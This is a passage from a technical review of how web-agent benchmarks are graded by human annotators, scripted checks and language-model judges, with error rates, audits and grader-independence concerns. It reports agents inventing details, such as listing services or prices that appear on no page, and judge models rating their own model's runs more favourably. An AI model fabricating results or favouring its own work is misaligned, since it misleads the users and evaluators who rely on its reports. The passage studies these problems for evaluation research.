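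Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier helped the annotators see real failures they had missed. One annotator's comments on three runs support this. In the first, the agent had to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator trusted the result because the agent had set the right filters and sorted by price, but a cheaper car was visible in the listings. In the second, the agent found the names of some Brooklyn transit maps but never gave them to the user. In the third, the agent listed services at UPS pick-up points, but those services did not appear in any screenshot. The annotator had at first accepted them because they sounded like things UPS offers.

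The other explanation is that the annotators deferred to the verifier. They saw its detailed critique and were asked whether they agreed, and agreeing takes less effort than going back through dozens of screenshots. In 33 of the 34 changes, they moved to the verifier's position. The Porsche and UPS examples show that one annotator had good reasons for changing some verdicts, but not how often that was true. No comparison group took a second look without the verifier's output, so the second look alone may have caused some of the changes.

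The shift towards failure doesn't show whether the annotators were correcting themselves or giving in to the verifier, because either would produce it. The verifier is strict. In the first round, it differed from the final human verdict on 22 runs, and in 18 of those it failed a run that the people had passed, so most of the changes had to be from success to failure.

After the second round, the annotators' final verdicts still differed from the verifier's on ten runs, six of which the annotators passed. It is therefore unlikely that they simply deferred to the verifier, but they may still have done so in the harder cases.

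An experiment could separate the two explanations. First, a panel of experts who have not seen the verifier's output would settle the correct verdict on each run, pointing to the screenshots that prove it. The evaluator would then divide new graders at random into three groups, and all of them would grade the runs once on their own. For the second round:

- One group would look again with no new information.
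- Another would see the verifier's real reasoning.
- A third would see reasoning that included some false objections, such as a claim that a cheaper car was listed when it wasn't.

Graders who check the objections themselves would accept most of the true ones and reject most of the false ones. If they accepted 80% of the true objections and 10% of the false ones, the verifier would be helping them find failures, but if they accepted 70% of the false ones as well, they would mostly be following it. The group with no new information would show how many verdicts change just because people look twice.

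Asking the experts to re-grade only the 34 changed verdicts would take less work, but it would only show whether the new verdicts were right. It couldn't establish whether the graders had checked them, because people who blindly follow an accurate verifier are usually right too. Whether graders check the verdicts matters if someone uses the same procedure with a worse verifier.

The choice of labels also affects the verifier's measured agreement with people. Rosset and colleagues say that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, citing a kappa of 0.58 for these 106 runs. That figure uses the verdicts annotators gave after seeing the verifier's output. Against the verdicts they gave beforehand, kappa is 0.39, well below the 0.57 between the annotators themselves. The 0.58 is the fairer figure if the annotators were correcting real mistakes, but it is inflated if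 they were deferring to the verifier, because the verifier then helped produce the labels used to test it. Evaluators who run a second round like this should publish the success rate and the agreement from both rounds.

### Successes that an expert later rejected

Human graders can also be too generous when no machine is involved. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-grade 30 runs from AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 web-agent runs with human verdicts. The original annotators had marked all 30 as successes, and the agent had finished each one within its step limit. The expert rejected eight, including one in which the agent had to open the item with a desktop screenshot as its image but chose one with a phone screenshot.

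That example looks like a mistake by the original annotator. Others may reflect a difference in standards, because the expert applied Rosset and colleagues' definition of outcome success. Only one person did the re-grading, and nobody re-graded the runs marked as failures, so the re-grading could only lower the number of successes.

Rosset and colleagues call the result a false positive rate of about 27%, but the sample contained only passes, so it can be used to estimate only precision, which is 73%.

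The sample is small, so the share of wrong passes could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. In AgentRewardBench, agents finished 595 runs within the step limit, and the original annotators passed 312 of them, or 52.4%. If 27% of those passes were wrong, the success rate would fall to about 38%. When researchers test an automatic judge against these labels, some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be the annotators' mistakes.

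### What manual grading costs

Careerflow, which supplies people to grade and label data for AI developers, gives a public price for human grading in *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*. It charges $3,500 to grade all 300 Online-Mind2Web runs, or $11.67 each, and $10 for each additional run. The price includes several reviewers per run and a quality check that settles disagreements.

A company can easily afford $3,500 to support a major announcement, but regular testing costs much more. A team that tested a new version of its agent on all 300 tasks every week would pay $3,500 the first time and $3,000 each week after that, or $156,500 in the first year. It would also have to wait for the results, because OSU NLP Group says reviews of leaderboard submissions now take a few days.

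Grading in-house avoids the fee but still takes a lot of time. Xue and colleagues found that Operator's runs often had more than 100 screenshots. If a grader needs five minutes per run, the 654 verdicts in the example above take about 55 hours. Skimming is faster, but a reviewer who skims would miss failures like those in the Porsche and UPS runs.

### Who employs the graders, and what they know

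People who grade agents often work for a company with an interest in the result. Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI graded OpenAI's Operator, a competitor of their company's own agent. Browserbase tested models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and reported that Google's came first. It had partnered with Google DeepMind to help train and evaluate that model. These interests don't show that the verdicts were biased, but they give readers more reason to want the records of the runs, which Browserbase, to its credit, published.

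Hiring an outside company doesn't fully solve the problem, because the developer is usually the customer. Kohli (2026), in *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*, says Careerflow has no stake in any agent's result. But the developer pays the fee and could take its next job elsewhere. Part of the fee goes to the Ohio State group that maintains the leaderboard. The fee is flat, however, so Careerflow earns the same whether the agent passes or fails.

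Contact between the grader and the customer is probably a bigger concern. Careerflow describes grading Blink, a browser agent whose developer wanted to announce a top score. Careerflow and the developer shared a messaging channel and discussed how to treat tasks with no clear final answer. The developer also received daily reports and had a dashboard that showed what the reviewers were concluding.

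Blink reported a perfect score after reviewers had found at least two doubtful runs. In one, the task asked for the "top buys" of 2025 and the agent answered from a list for 2026. The reviewer flagged this "for the team to decide on", which in the case study usually means Blink's team. In the other, the chart the task asked for was just below the visible part of the page, so the reviewers marked the task for a re-run.

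Two runs change the success rate on a 300-task benchmark by only 0.67 percentage points, but here that is enough to raise it from 99.3% to 100%. The first run looks like an ordinary failure. The second may have been a real success with incomplete evidence, but a re-run also gives the agent another attempt. An evaluator can avoid these doubts by setting the rules before grading starts, withholding the verdicts from the developer until they are final, and publishing every re-run. The benchmark's maintainers could also collect the fee and choose the graders themselves.

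Ideally, graders would not know which agent they are judging. Suppose that 10% of runs are borderline, and that graders pass two-thirds of these for an agent they admire but only one-third for its rival. The favoured agent gains 3.3 points over its rival, which is enough to change the order of two closely matched agents, even if graders never pass a clear failure.

Graders may recognize an agent even after its name is removed. Its screenshots may cover the whole page or have numbered boxes drawn on them, and its actions may be recorded in a distinctive format. To hide the agent's identity, the evaluator can convert the actions to a common format, crop the screenshots where this doesn't remove evidence, and mix runs from several agents in random order.

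A company that grades one agent at a time cannot hide which agent produced the runs by shuffling them, but it can mix in other agents' runs whose verdicts experts have already settled. These would make the agent harder to identify and show how often the graders are wrong. At Careerflow's price for additional runs, adding 30 would cost $300.

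## Grading by scripted checks

Grading a run with a script costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time, and the script can inspect files and settings that don't appear in screenshots. But someone has to write the script's rule before any agent attempts the task, so the rule covers only the solutions that person thought of. Scripts therefore tend to reject successful runs more often than they accept failed ones.

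### What a script inspects

The simplest evidence is the agent's answer, which WebArena's scripts compare with a stored reference. WebArena also includes questions that have no answer. One asks for a shop's phone number, which the site doesn't list, and the agent passes by reporting that the task is impossible.

For navigation tasks, a script can check the web address. The documentation for ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, a repaired version of the WebArena benchmark, gives the example "Open my todos page". The agent passes if it reaches the address ending in "/dashboard/todos" and reports that it has finished.

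Other scripts look for a particular element on a page, such as a price or a selected filter. These checks break easily when the site changes. Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld and found a task about the cheapest hotel in New York whose script looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code. If TripAdvisor rearranged the page, every agent would fail.

Some WebArena scripts query the site's database instead of reading the page. WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in ServiceNow's business software, also queries the database to check the fields of stored records.

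On a desktop, the script can open the finished document or read a system setting. Such evidence may never appear on screen, so even people struggle to judge some runs from screenshots alone (Cui, Huang and colleagues, *Agentic Reward Modeling*, 2026).

### How a correct answer fails

In one task in ServiceNow's documentation, the agent must report the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The agent returns the counts 12, 7, 5, 9 and 5, and labels the months "Jan", "Feb", "March", "April" and "May". The stored answer has the same counts but writes the first two months as "january" and "february", so a script that compares the text exactly would fail this run.

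Loosening the rule can let wrong answers pass. A script that only looked for the five counts would accept "Jan", but it would also pass an agent that had matched the counts to the wrong months. The repaired check converts each month to a standard spelling and each count to a number, then compares the pairs, so it accepts "Jan" but rejects counts matched to the wrong months.

Checks on web pages and documents can be too strict in the same way. Epoch AI describes an OSWorld task that asks for cars available at Boston's airport "from the 10th to the 11th of next month". The script also requires noon on both days, which the instruction never mentions. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes another task that asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. An agent might format each paragraph separately or select both together, which also changes the blank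 line between them. Either method does what the user asked, but a script that compares the document with a single stored solution will reject one of them.

### How scripts compared with experts in AgentRewardBench

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by agents built on four language models. The tasks came from WebArena, VisualWebArena (where tasks also depend on images), AssistantBench, WorkArena and its harder successor, WorkArena++. An expert reviewed each run and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself. The researchers compared the expert verdicts with the results from the benchmarks' own scripts and from 12 language-model judges.

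When a script passed a run, the expert agreed 83.8% of the time. No judge reached 70% on this measure. But the scripts failed 44.1% of the runs that the experts considered successful. One rejected answer, "Acadia National Park", was valid but didn't match the stored text exactly.

Based on these two figures, the scripts reported about two-thirds of the success rate that the experts did. For every 100 runs that the experts judged successful, the scripts passed about 56, plus about 11 that the experts judged failures, for a total of 67.

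The scripts' false positive rate was much lower, at an estimated 4%. This estimate assumes that about 27% of all runs succeeded, a figure derived from two counts. Rosset and colleagues counted 707 runs in the collection that exceeded their step limit, and the experts had marked 94% of them as failures. Adding the other 6% to the 312 successes among the remaining runs gives the overall success rate.

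A grader with these error rates understates the success rates of good agents the most. It would report about 14% for an agent that truly succeeds on 20% of tasks, but only 46% for one that succeeds on 80%. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on WebArena fit this pattern. The experts found that it succeeded on 55.1% of tasks, while the script reported 30.8%, close to the roughly 33% expected from the average error rates.

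The experts' mistakes probably explain part of the gap. Rosset and colleagues rejected eight of the 30 successes they re-graded. If the same share of Claude's successes on WebArena were wrong, its true rate would be about 40%, still nine points above the script's figure.

The high precision makes scripts useful for collecting successful runs as training examples, because missing some of them does little harm. It is much less helpful for measuring how often an agent succeeds.

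### An audit of 150 recorded failures

Lù and colleagues measured how many successes the scripts missed. Dong and colleagues examined recorded failures to see how many were the agent's fault. They took 93 runs from AgentRewardBench and 57 from OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of OSWorld. They set aside eight other runs to calibrate their grading instructions.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet each graded all 150 runs without seeing the other's labels. They read the agent's reasoning and actions, looked at the screenshots, and chose one of four explanations for the recorded failure:

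- The agent really failed.
- The agent succeeded but the checker rejected the result.
- The task was broken.
- The evidence was insufficient.

If the agent had really failed, the models also recorded what went wrong, such as a bad plan or a click on the wrong button.

The two models disagreed about 74 of the 150 runs. They chose the same one of the four explanations for 139 runs (92.7%), so most of the disagreements were about why the agent had failed. Two groups of people, working separately and without seeing the models' labels, then reviewed all 74 runs and 30 of the 76 on which the models had fully agreed. When the groups agreed, their label was final, and a majority vote settled the rest. The 46 runs that people did not review kept the label both models had given.

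Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. Checkers rejected 16 successful runs (10.7%), and the other seven (4.7%) came from the broken tasks described earlier.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Checker errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
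| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same share of wrong verdicts but need different fixes. All five errors on WebArena occurred because the script matched answers too strictly. In one run, the agent correctly listed five posts that each recommended a single book, but the script marked the answer wrong. All five errors on AssistantBench came from broken tasks, so a better answer check would not have prevented them.

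WorkArena's checks may have made no errors in the 24 sampled runs because a stored record has definite fields and values, which leave less room for different correct results. But finding no errors in so few runs is compatible with a true error rate as high as 14%. The interval for WebArena runs from about 10% to 42%. The overall figure also depends on how many runs the researchers took from each benchmark, so it shouldn't be used to correct the score on any one of them.

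The published interval accounts for chance in which runs were chosen, but not for uncertainty about the labels. Two groups of people reviewed 104 runs, and one judged 20.2% of the failure verdicts wrong while the other judged 13.5% wrong. GPT-5.5 also judged 13.5% wrong, and Claude Sonnet 7.7%. The two human groups agreed on the label for 85.6% of these runs (kappa 0.59), although the sample deliberately included the difficult cases.

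Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 identified eight checker errors instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet identified six instead of 10. An outsider who has only a text log of the agent's actions will probably miss many wrongly rejected runs.

The audit sampled only runs recorded as failures, so it did not measure false positives. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and the checker wrongly rejected 10.7% of the 40 failures, correcting those verdicts raises the success rate to 64.3%. But if four of the 60 passes were also wrong, the corrected rate would be only 60.3%. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say an audit of passes is still needed.

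Dong and colleagues' result for WebArena is lower than the one for Claude 3.7. The script gave Claude 3.7 a success rate of 30.8% and the experts gave it 55.1%, so at least 35% of the runs that the script failed must have been successes. That figure is still within Dong and colleagues' wide interval for WebArena. They also drew runs from several agents, and a weaker agent produces fewer successes for the script to reject.

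### When script errors distort a comparison

Developers often use scripts to compare versions of the same agent, which is safe only if the scripts' grading errors affect each version equally. Gan and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks with a module that summarised its progress after every action. According to the script, the agent completed 29.7% of tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 26.1% with a limit of 25, so allowing more steps seemed to make the agent worse.

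Human reviewers reclassified nine failures as successes at 15 steps and 14 at 25 steps. This brought the success rates to 35.2% and 34.5% and removed almost all of the apparent decline. Across four versions of the agent, they reclassified 47 failures. The reclassified runs made up between 15.5% and 24.6% of each version's corrected total of successes.

Strict answer formats caused some of these errors. In other runs, the agent made the requested change but the final rule missed it. In others, the agent reached a valid result and then ended the run with an action the script didn't accept. A longer step limit may give an agent more chances to make this last mistake, though Gan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

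### Repairs to WebArena

*WebArena Verified* audits all 812 WebArena tasks, clarifying ambiguous instructions and correcting checks that didn't match them. It keeps the original websites but changes how the agent reports its work. The agent must now state whether it retrieved information, changed something or navigated to a page, and give a status and any data in separate fields. If a task is impossible, the agent must choose a specific error, such as "not found" or "permission denied", instead of answering "N/A".

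Scripts now convert dates, currencies and other common data types to a standard form, as in the example with months. They no longer search the answer for a piece of text or use a language model to compare phrasings. For changes to a site, they check what the site stored.

The new version also saves the requests the browser sends and the responses it receives. With this record and the agent's answer, an evaluator can grade an old run again without restarting the website. This helps when somebody repairs a rule, because applying the old and new rules to the same runs shows how much of a change in score comes from the grading.

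For one baseline agent, the repairs reduced false negatives by about 11%. The abstract doesn't specify whether this means 11 percentage points or 11% of the previous false negatives. From a starting rate of 44%, the false negative rate would fall to 33% under the first reading and 39% under the second.

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested agents on the 623 revised tasks that use a single website, and still labelled 42 of them (6.7%) bad or impossible. The researchers also had to adapt the checks, because their own agent works through the websites' programming interfaces instead of clicking through pages, and so doesn't always produce the browser traffic that the new scripts inspect. They graded such tasks by the agent's answer or the final state of the site. Checks on browser traffic are more robust to page redesigns, but they can penalise an agent that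 completes the task in a different way.

*WebChoreArena* (2025) tries to prevent the problem when tasks are written. WebArena had rejected reasonable answers because the instructions or the expected answer format were vague, so *WebChoreArena* told annotators to remove ambiguity from both the instructions and the grading criteria for its tasks on four of the WebArena sites. This should make the scripts more reliable, but it also makes the tasks less like the vague requests people often give an assistant.

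The "Hard" subset of WebArena Verified, the repaired benchmark, has 137 tasks in the paper's abstract but 258 in the current documentation, so two scores on "WebArena Verified Hard" may cover different tasks.

### Repairs to OSWorld

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before releasing it in April 2024. Over the next 15 months, users still reported about 300 problems. A team of about ten people spent roughly two months on repairs and released the result as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025.

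The team mostly changed the scripts and left the instructions alone where it could, to keep scores more comparable. It added reference solutions to some tasks so that an agent could get full marks for any of several results. For spreadsheets, the scripts stopped penalising harmless differences such as a missing dollar sign. Image checks allowed small variations in colour, and web checks relied more on URLs than on page structure. The team also replaced websites that blocked agents and moved booking dates further into the future.

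XLANG Lab reran many agents on the new version, but its announcement reports no set of runs graded with both the old and new scripts, so the effect of the repairs on scores is unknown. Epoch AI warns that fixing tasks that were too hard or impossible can look like progress by the agents. It also found that XLANG Lab had changed about 10% of the instructions again after the July release, which makes scores from different months harder to compare.

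According to Epoch AI, about 10% of the tasks still had serious errors. In one, the agent had to calculate a median price. The stored answer was 24.93, but the correct one appeared to be 25.27, so an agent that did the calculation properly would fail.

Cui and colleagues measured the effect of the remaining errors on 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks, where the scripts gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a success rate of 55.9%. Two human annotators reviewed its runs and found 37 and 35 successes that the scripts had rejected. Adding either number raises the success rate to about 66%, so more than a fifth of the runs recorded as failures were successes. Dong and colleagues found checker errors in only 14% of their OSWorld failures, but they had just 57 runs, so their result is compatible with the higher figure.

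These errors also affect research on other graders, because researchers often treat the script's verdict as the truth. Cui and colleagues built a language-model judge that can inspect the machine as well as the screenshots. On the same runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge agreed with the scripts 83.1% of the time and with people 92.9% of the time. Researchers who used only the scripts would have counted many of the scripts' mistakes as the judge's.

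### When a check passes a failed run

A script can also accept a bad result because it checks less than the instruction asks for. One OSWorld task begins with a spreadsheet at 260% zoom and asks the agent to zoom out a little. Epoch AI found that the script only checks whether the zoom level has fallen. An agent that reduced it to 10% would pass, although the user could no longer read the cells.

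In an example ServiceNow gives from the original WebArena, an agent was supposed to find some information but only opened the page that contained it. The script checked whether the agent had reached the right page, so the run passed even though the user never received the answer. The repaired version fails this run because the agent must also report that it was retrieving information.

Scripts that inspect only the final state do not check how the agent reached it. This usually doesn't matter, since a user who wants a file renamed probably won't care whether the agent used a menu or typed a command. But it matters when the instruction specifies the method. Dong and colleagues describe a design task that requires a particular set of tools, where an agent could produce an equivalent object with other tools and still pass.

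Measurements of this error vary widely. In AgentRewardBench, the experts rejected 16.2% of the runs that scripts had passed. Cui and colleagues had people review every pass on OSWorld-Verified and found no false positives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone had about 200 passes, so the true share of wrong passes on those tasks is probably below 2%.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found many more weaknesses by testing the checks directly. They examined 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work in real software, and found that the checks for 27 of them accepted a wrong result or rejected a right one. Their audit recorded 91 findings of checks being too lenient and 29 of checks being too strict.

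These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Cui and colleagues. The two studies use different benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues test checks on specially prepared results, including deliberately incomplete ones. A lenient check inflates an agent's success rate only when the agent produces a wrong result that the check accepts. The zoom-level check, for example, is defective for every agent but gives a false positive only when an agent zooms out too far. A low false positive rate for one agent may therefore not hold for another that makes different mistakes.

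## Grading by language-model judges

A language-model judge can grade tasks that have no stored answer, such as finding a suitable hotel, without the evaluator writing a script for each one. But it can check only the parts of the run that it receives, so it cannot verify a price if the page showing that price isn't included in its input.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of automatic graders, represents the usual judge as a function ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work to be judged, C is the additional material the evaluator supplies, and ŷ is the verdict. Judges for web agents have improved mainly because evaluators have chosen C better, and the newest judges also collect evidence themselves.

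### Screenshots and the agent's answer

Autonomous Evaluation, a judge from 2024, grades a run using only the last screenshot. This is enough when the last page shows everything that matters, such as an order confirmation with the item, size and address, but it can miss earlier mistakes. If an agent asked for the cheapest hotel opens the third-cheapest and stops, the last screenshot shows that hotel's page but not the two cheaper hotels.

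WebVoyager's evaluator receives the task, the agent's final answer and a chosen number of screenshots, counted back from the end of the run. It does not receive the list of actions. He and colleagues varied the number of screenshots on 300 runs and compared GPT-4V's verdicts with those of people:

| Screenshots supplied | Agreement with people | Kappa | Success rate according to GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
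| Last one | 75.3% | 0.51 | 47.7% |
| Last two | 79.7% | 0.59 | 55.3% |
| Last three | 81.3% | 0.62 | 54.3% |
| Whole run | 85.3% | 0.70 | 58.3% |

When GPT-4V was given one screenshot of each run, the success rate was more than ten points lower than when it was given the whole run, probably because it marked runs as failures when it couldn't find the evidence.

The reported success rate also depends on which model is the judge. He et al. used three models both as agents and as judges. Claude 3 Opus judged 61.6% of its own runs successful and about 55% of the other two models' runs, but both of the other judges gave Claude's runs the lowest success rate. GPT-4V and GPT-4o also rated their own runs highest, but by less than two percentage points.

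### Why false answers and long runs mislead a judge

Under WebVoyager's evaluator prompt, the judge should trust the screenshots over the answer when the two contradict each other. If the answer contains something that doesn't appear in any screenshot, the judge should "choose to believe the content". The second rule gives the agent the benefit of the doubt when the relevant page is missing from the screenshots, but it also lets an invented detail pass as long as nothing on screen contradicts it.

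Xue and colleagues found that false answers were a main reason this evaluator disagreed with people. In one run, Browser Use had to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan. It listed Hondas with prices and mileages, but the cars were in Wisconsin and California. In another run, it described a job as the most recent without sorting the listings by date. Both answers look complete, and a judge that doesn't see the agent's actions is unlikely to notice that it never sorted the jobs.

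A judge can also miss evidence in long runs. By default, WebVoyager's evaluator keeps at most the last 30 screenshots, so it would ignore the first 70 of a 100-screenshot run. Supplying all of them avoids this loss, but then the judge has to find a small detail among many pages. For example, Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that reported a 6.2% improvement in an image-captioning score when the research abstract it had opened gave 2.8%, a mistake a judge can catch only by reading that number on that page.

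Xue and colleagues compared how often the judges' verdicts matched people's on Operator's shorter and longer runs. Agreement fell considerably on longer runs for Autonomous Evaluation and WebVoyager's evaluator. It stayed fairly high for WebJudge, the team's own judge, even at 80 actions.

### WebJudge selects the screenshots

WebJudge grades a run in three steps:

1. **Key points.** A language model reads the task and lists the requirements it explicitly states, such as a location and a minimum rating.
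2. **Key screenshots.** The model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those that score at least 3.
3. **Verdict.** The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots with its earlier comments on them, and the full list of actions. It explains its reasoning and answers "success" or "failure".

The last prompt also requires the agent to use a sorting or filtering function for words such as "cheapest" and "best", unless the page already displays every available item. If a task asks for exactly two beds, an agent that filters for two or more fails. An empty list of results can still count as a success if the agent performed the search correctly.

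With o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of Online-Mind2Web runs, compared with 79.5% for Autonomous Evaluation and 78.7% for WebVoyager's evaluator. Xue and colleagues' annotators, like WebJudge, graded runs without the agent's final answer, which may explain part of WebJudge's lead. WebVoyager's evaluator might correctly fail a run because its final answer was wrong, and this would count as a disagreement if the annotators had passed the run.

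WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer because some agents don't provide one and others invent things. Xue and colleagues also argue that a judge is less likely to favour its own model when its input is mostly web pages rather than text the model wrote. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

WebJudge overstated the success rates of all six agents by an average of 7.8 points when it used GPT-4o, but understated all six by an average of 3.8 points when it used o4-mini. With o4-mini, it understated Claude Computer Use 3.7's rate by 9 points and Operator's by only 3, which widened the gap between these two agents from 5 points to 11.

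WebJudge needs one model call per screenshot and two more for the other steps, which becomes expensive on long runs. Xue and colleagues therefore trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to score the screenshots, leaving two calls to a large model. Average agreement rose to 87.0%. On the three agents whose runs they excluded from the training data, agreement was 86.0%, compared with 84.1% when o4-mini handled every step.

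### The Universal Verifier writes criteria first

WebJudge scores each screenshot for its relevance to the task as a whole. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier instead looks for evidence separately for each requirement. It has ten steps:

1. Write separate scoring criteria from the instruction alone, without looking at the run.
2. Score every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
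3. Select the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, up to a fixed number.
4. Extract the evidence in each selected screenshot that bears on its criterion.
5. Use this evidence to decide which conditional criteria apply.
6. Compare the assumptions behind the criteria with what the screenshots show, and record a score based only on the agent's actions.
7. Score all the criteria again using the screenshots, which override the agent's claims.
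8. Look for unrequested side effects, deduct points for them and produce the process score.
9. Decide whether the user's goal was achieved.
10. Identify where each failure happened and classify it.

For a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, this took 65 model calls, although 57 of them could run in parallel.

An early version of the judge wrote the criteria and scored the run in a single call, and it tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. It also often added requirements that weren't in the task. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. The old criteria also required ticket information and links, so the agent scored 5 of 9 points and failed. Without the added requirements, it scored 5 of 6 and passed.

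Criteria can also deduct points twice for the same mistake. An agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The verifier deducted points for the wrong choice, but did not deduct points a second time when the agent looked up Timberlake's net worth. Avoiding the second deduction helps only the process score, since the user still received the wrong answer.

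The verifier requires much more evidence for the agent's answer than WebVoyager's evaluator does. A price that appears in no screenshot counts as a fabrication and fails the run. A run also fails if the answer is based on an incomplete search, such as naming the best hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its two divisions. But the agent may report that there is no online booking system if none of the pages shows one and there's no other reason to expect one.

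*EVIDENT* (November 2026) separates the evidence from the verdict even more strictly. Its judge first lists what is visible in the screenshots, including prices, selected filters and icons. At this stage it may not compare the list with the agent's answer or decide whether the task succeeded. The agent's own reasoning counts as evidence only if the same information appears on screen.

### One run through both judges

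Rosset and colleagues give an example in which the agent has to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. The run has 14 screenshots, numbered 0 to 13.

The Universal Verifier writes three criteria: identify the recommended face wash, find it on Amazon, and proceed with the purchase until the agent would need the user's permission to continue. It then scores the screenshots on a scale up to 10. For the first criterion, screenshots 8 and 9 score 9 and 10 respectively. For the purchase, the last screenshot scores 10. After checking the agent's record against the screenshots, the verifier deducts a point because the agent wrote the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron". The agent loses no points for stopping before payment, because the purchase criterion requires it to stop there.

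Applying WebJudge's prompts to the same run by hand gives a less certain result. The key points would be finding the best face wash according to either magazine and buying it on Amazon. WebJudge would keep the screenshots that scored at least 3 for the whole task, probably those showing the magazine's recommendation and the later Amazon pages. It would then read the list of actions and decide whether the run succeeded.

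Two of WebJudge's rules could cause it to fail the run. One requires the agent to use a sorting function when a task says "best", which makes little sense for a magazine's recommendation. The other requires the agent to submit something in some tasks, and this agent never submitted the order. WebJudge might detect "Caron" in the list of actions, but it could not check whether the agent's final message named the right product.

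It isn't obvious whether stopping before the purchase should count as success. A user who expected a delivery would say the task wasn't finished, but one who wants to approve every payment would be glad the agent stopped.

### Error rates on the same runs

Rosset and colleagues compared the three judges on CUAVerifierBench, which combines the 106 Fara-7B runs graded by Browserbase's annotators with 140 graded by in-house experts. They also replaced the models in the two older judges with GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses.

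The table gives each judge's outcome error rates and the success rate they imply. The implied rates come from the identity in the first section, using true success rates of 58% and 16% derived from the published results.

| Judge and model | In-house FPR | In-house FNR | Implied rate (people: 58%) | Browserbase FPR | Browserbase FNR | Implied rate (people: 16%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's evaluator, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 63% | 0.60 | 0.12 | 64% |
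| WebVoyager's evaluator, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 37% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 37% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 48% | 0.40 | 0.12 | 48% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 28% | 0.26 | 0.29 | 33% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 40% | 0.08 | 0.31 | 18% |

The Universal Verifier almost never passed a failed run, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. These wrong rejections hardly change the success rate on the Browserbase runs, where few succeeded, but they lower it by 18 percentage points on the in-house runs. WebVoyager's original evaluator comes closest to the human-judged rate on the in-house runs because the failures it passes and the successes it rejects largely cancel out. It gives almost the same rate on the Browserbase runs, even though the human-judged rate there is only about a quarter as high.

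Replacing the older judges' models with GPT-5.2 lowered the FPR and raised the FNR in all four comparisons. On the in-house runs, WebJudge's kappa fell from 0.44 to 0.33. When Xue and colleagues tested WebJudge on the AgentRewardBench runs, switching from GPT-4o to o4-mini similarly raised precision from 73.7% to 82.0% but lowered recall from 71.2% to 47.8%. A more careful model probably detects more small faults, and the older prompts give little guidance on which ones to ignore.

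The Universal Verifier's advantage comes from both its design and its model, although Rosset and colleagues credit only the design. Their other tests show that the design does help, since the verifier had a kappa of 0.59 with o4-mini on the in-house runs, compared with WebJudge's 0.44. But with GPT-4o, its false positive rate (FPR) was 0.36, so its near-zero FPR also depends on a strict model.

The in-house results probably also overstate how well the Universal Verifier works, because its designer had used those runs to improve it. The Browserbase runs are a better test of how it handles new cases, though the verifier's output influenced the final human labels for those runs.

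### Whose idea of success the judge applies

One researcher designed the Universal Verifier's prompts, which total about 2,000 lines. Some of the largest improvements came from rules about which faults to forgive. For example, an agent shouldn't fail merely because it assumed without evidence that most Coursera courses can be audited for free. The in-house annotators followed the same general guidelines as the verifier, so high agreement with them may show that the verifier matches this team's idea of success, which other users may not share.

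An experiment with automated research strengthens this objection. Rosset and colleagues gave a coding agent their general principles and the verifier's code, but not its prompts. The agent wrote new prompts and tested them on the in-house runs. With these prompts, the verifier's kappa levelled off at about 0.55, while the human expert's version had reached about 0.7. The principles and code were evidently not enough, and much of the difference came from specific judgments in the expert's prompts.

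Rosset and colleagues reply that people also disagree about success, and that the verifier agrees with the Browserbase annotators about as well as the annotators agree with each other. This is true of process success as well as outcomes. For process, the verifier's kappa is 0.43, which is within the range of 0.36 to 0.45 among the annotators. If the verifier disagrees with people no more than they disagree with each other, its standards can't be very unusual.

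For outcomes, however, the reply relies on verdicts that the annotators gave after seeing the verifier's output. Similar kappas can also come with different effects on the success rate. When the verifier disagreed with the annotators, it usually failed a run they had passed. It passed only about 14% of the runs, roughly half as many as the annotators had passed before seeing its output. An evaluator who adopts the verifier also adopts its rules about small faults, substitutions and payments, and should read them before comparing the resulting success rate with one from another judge.

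### Judges that look for their own evidence

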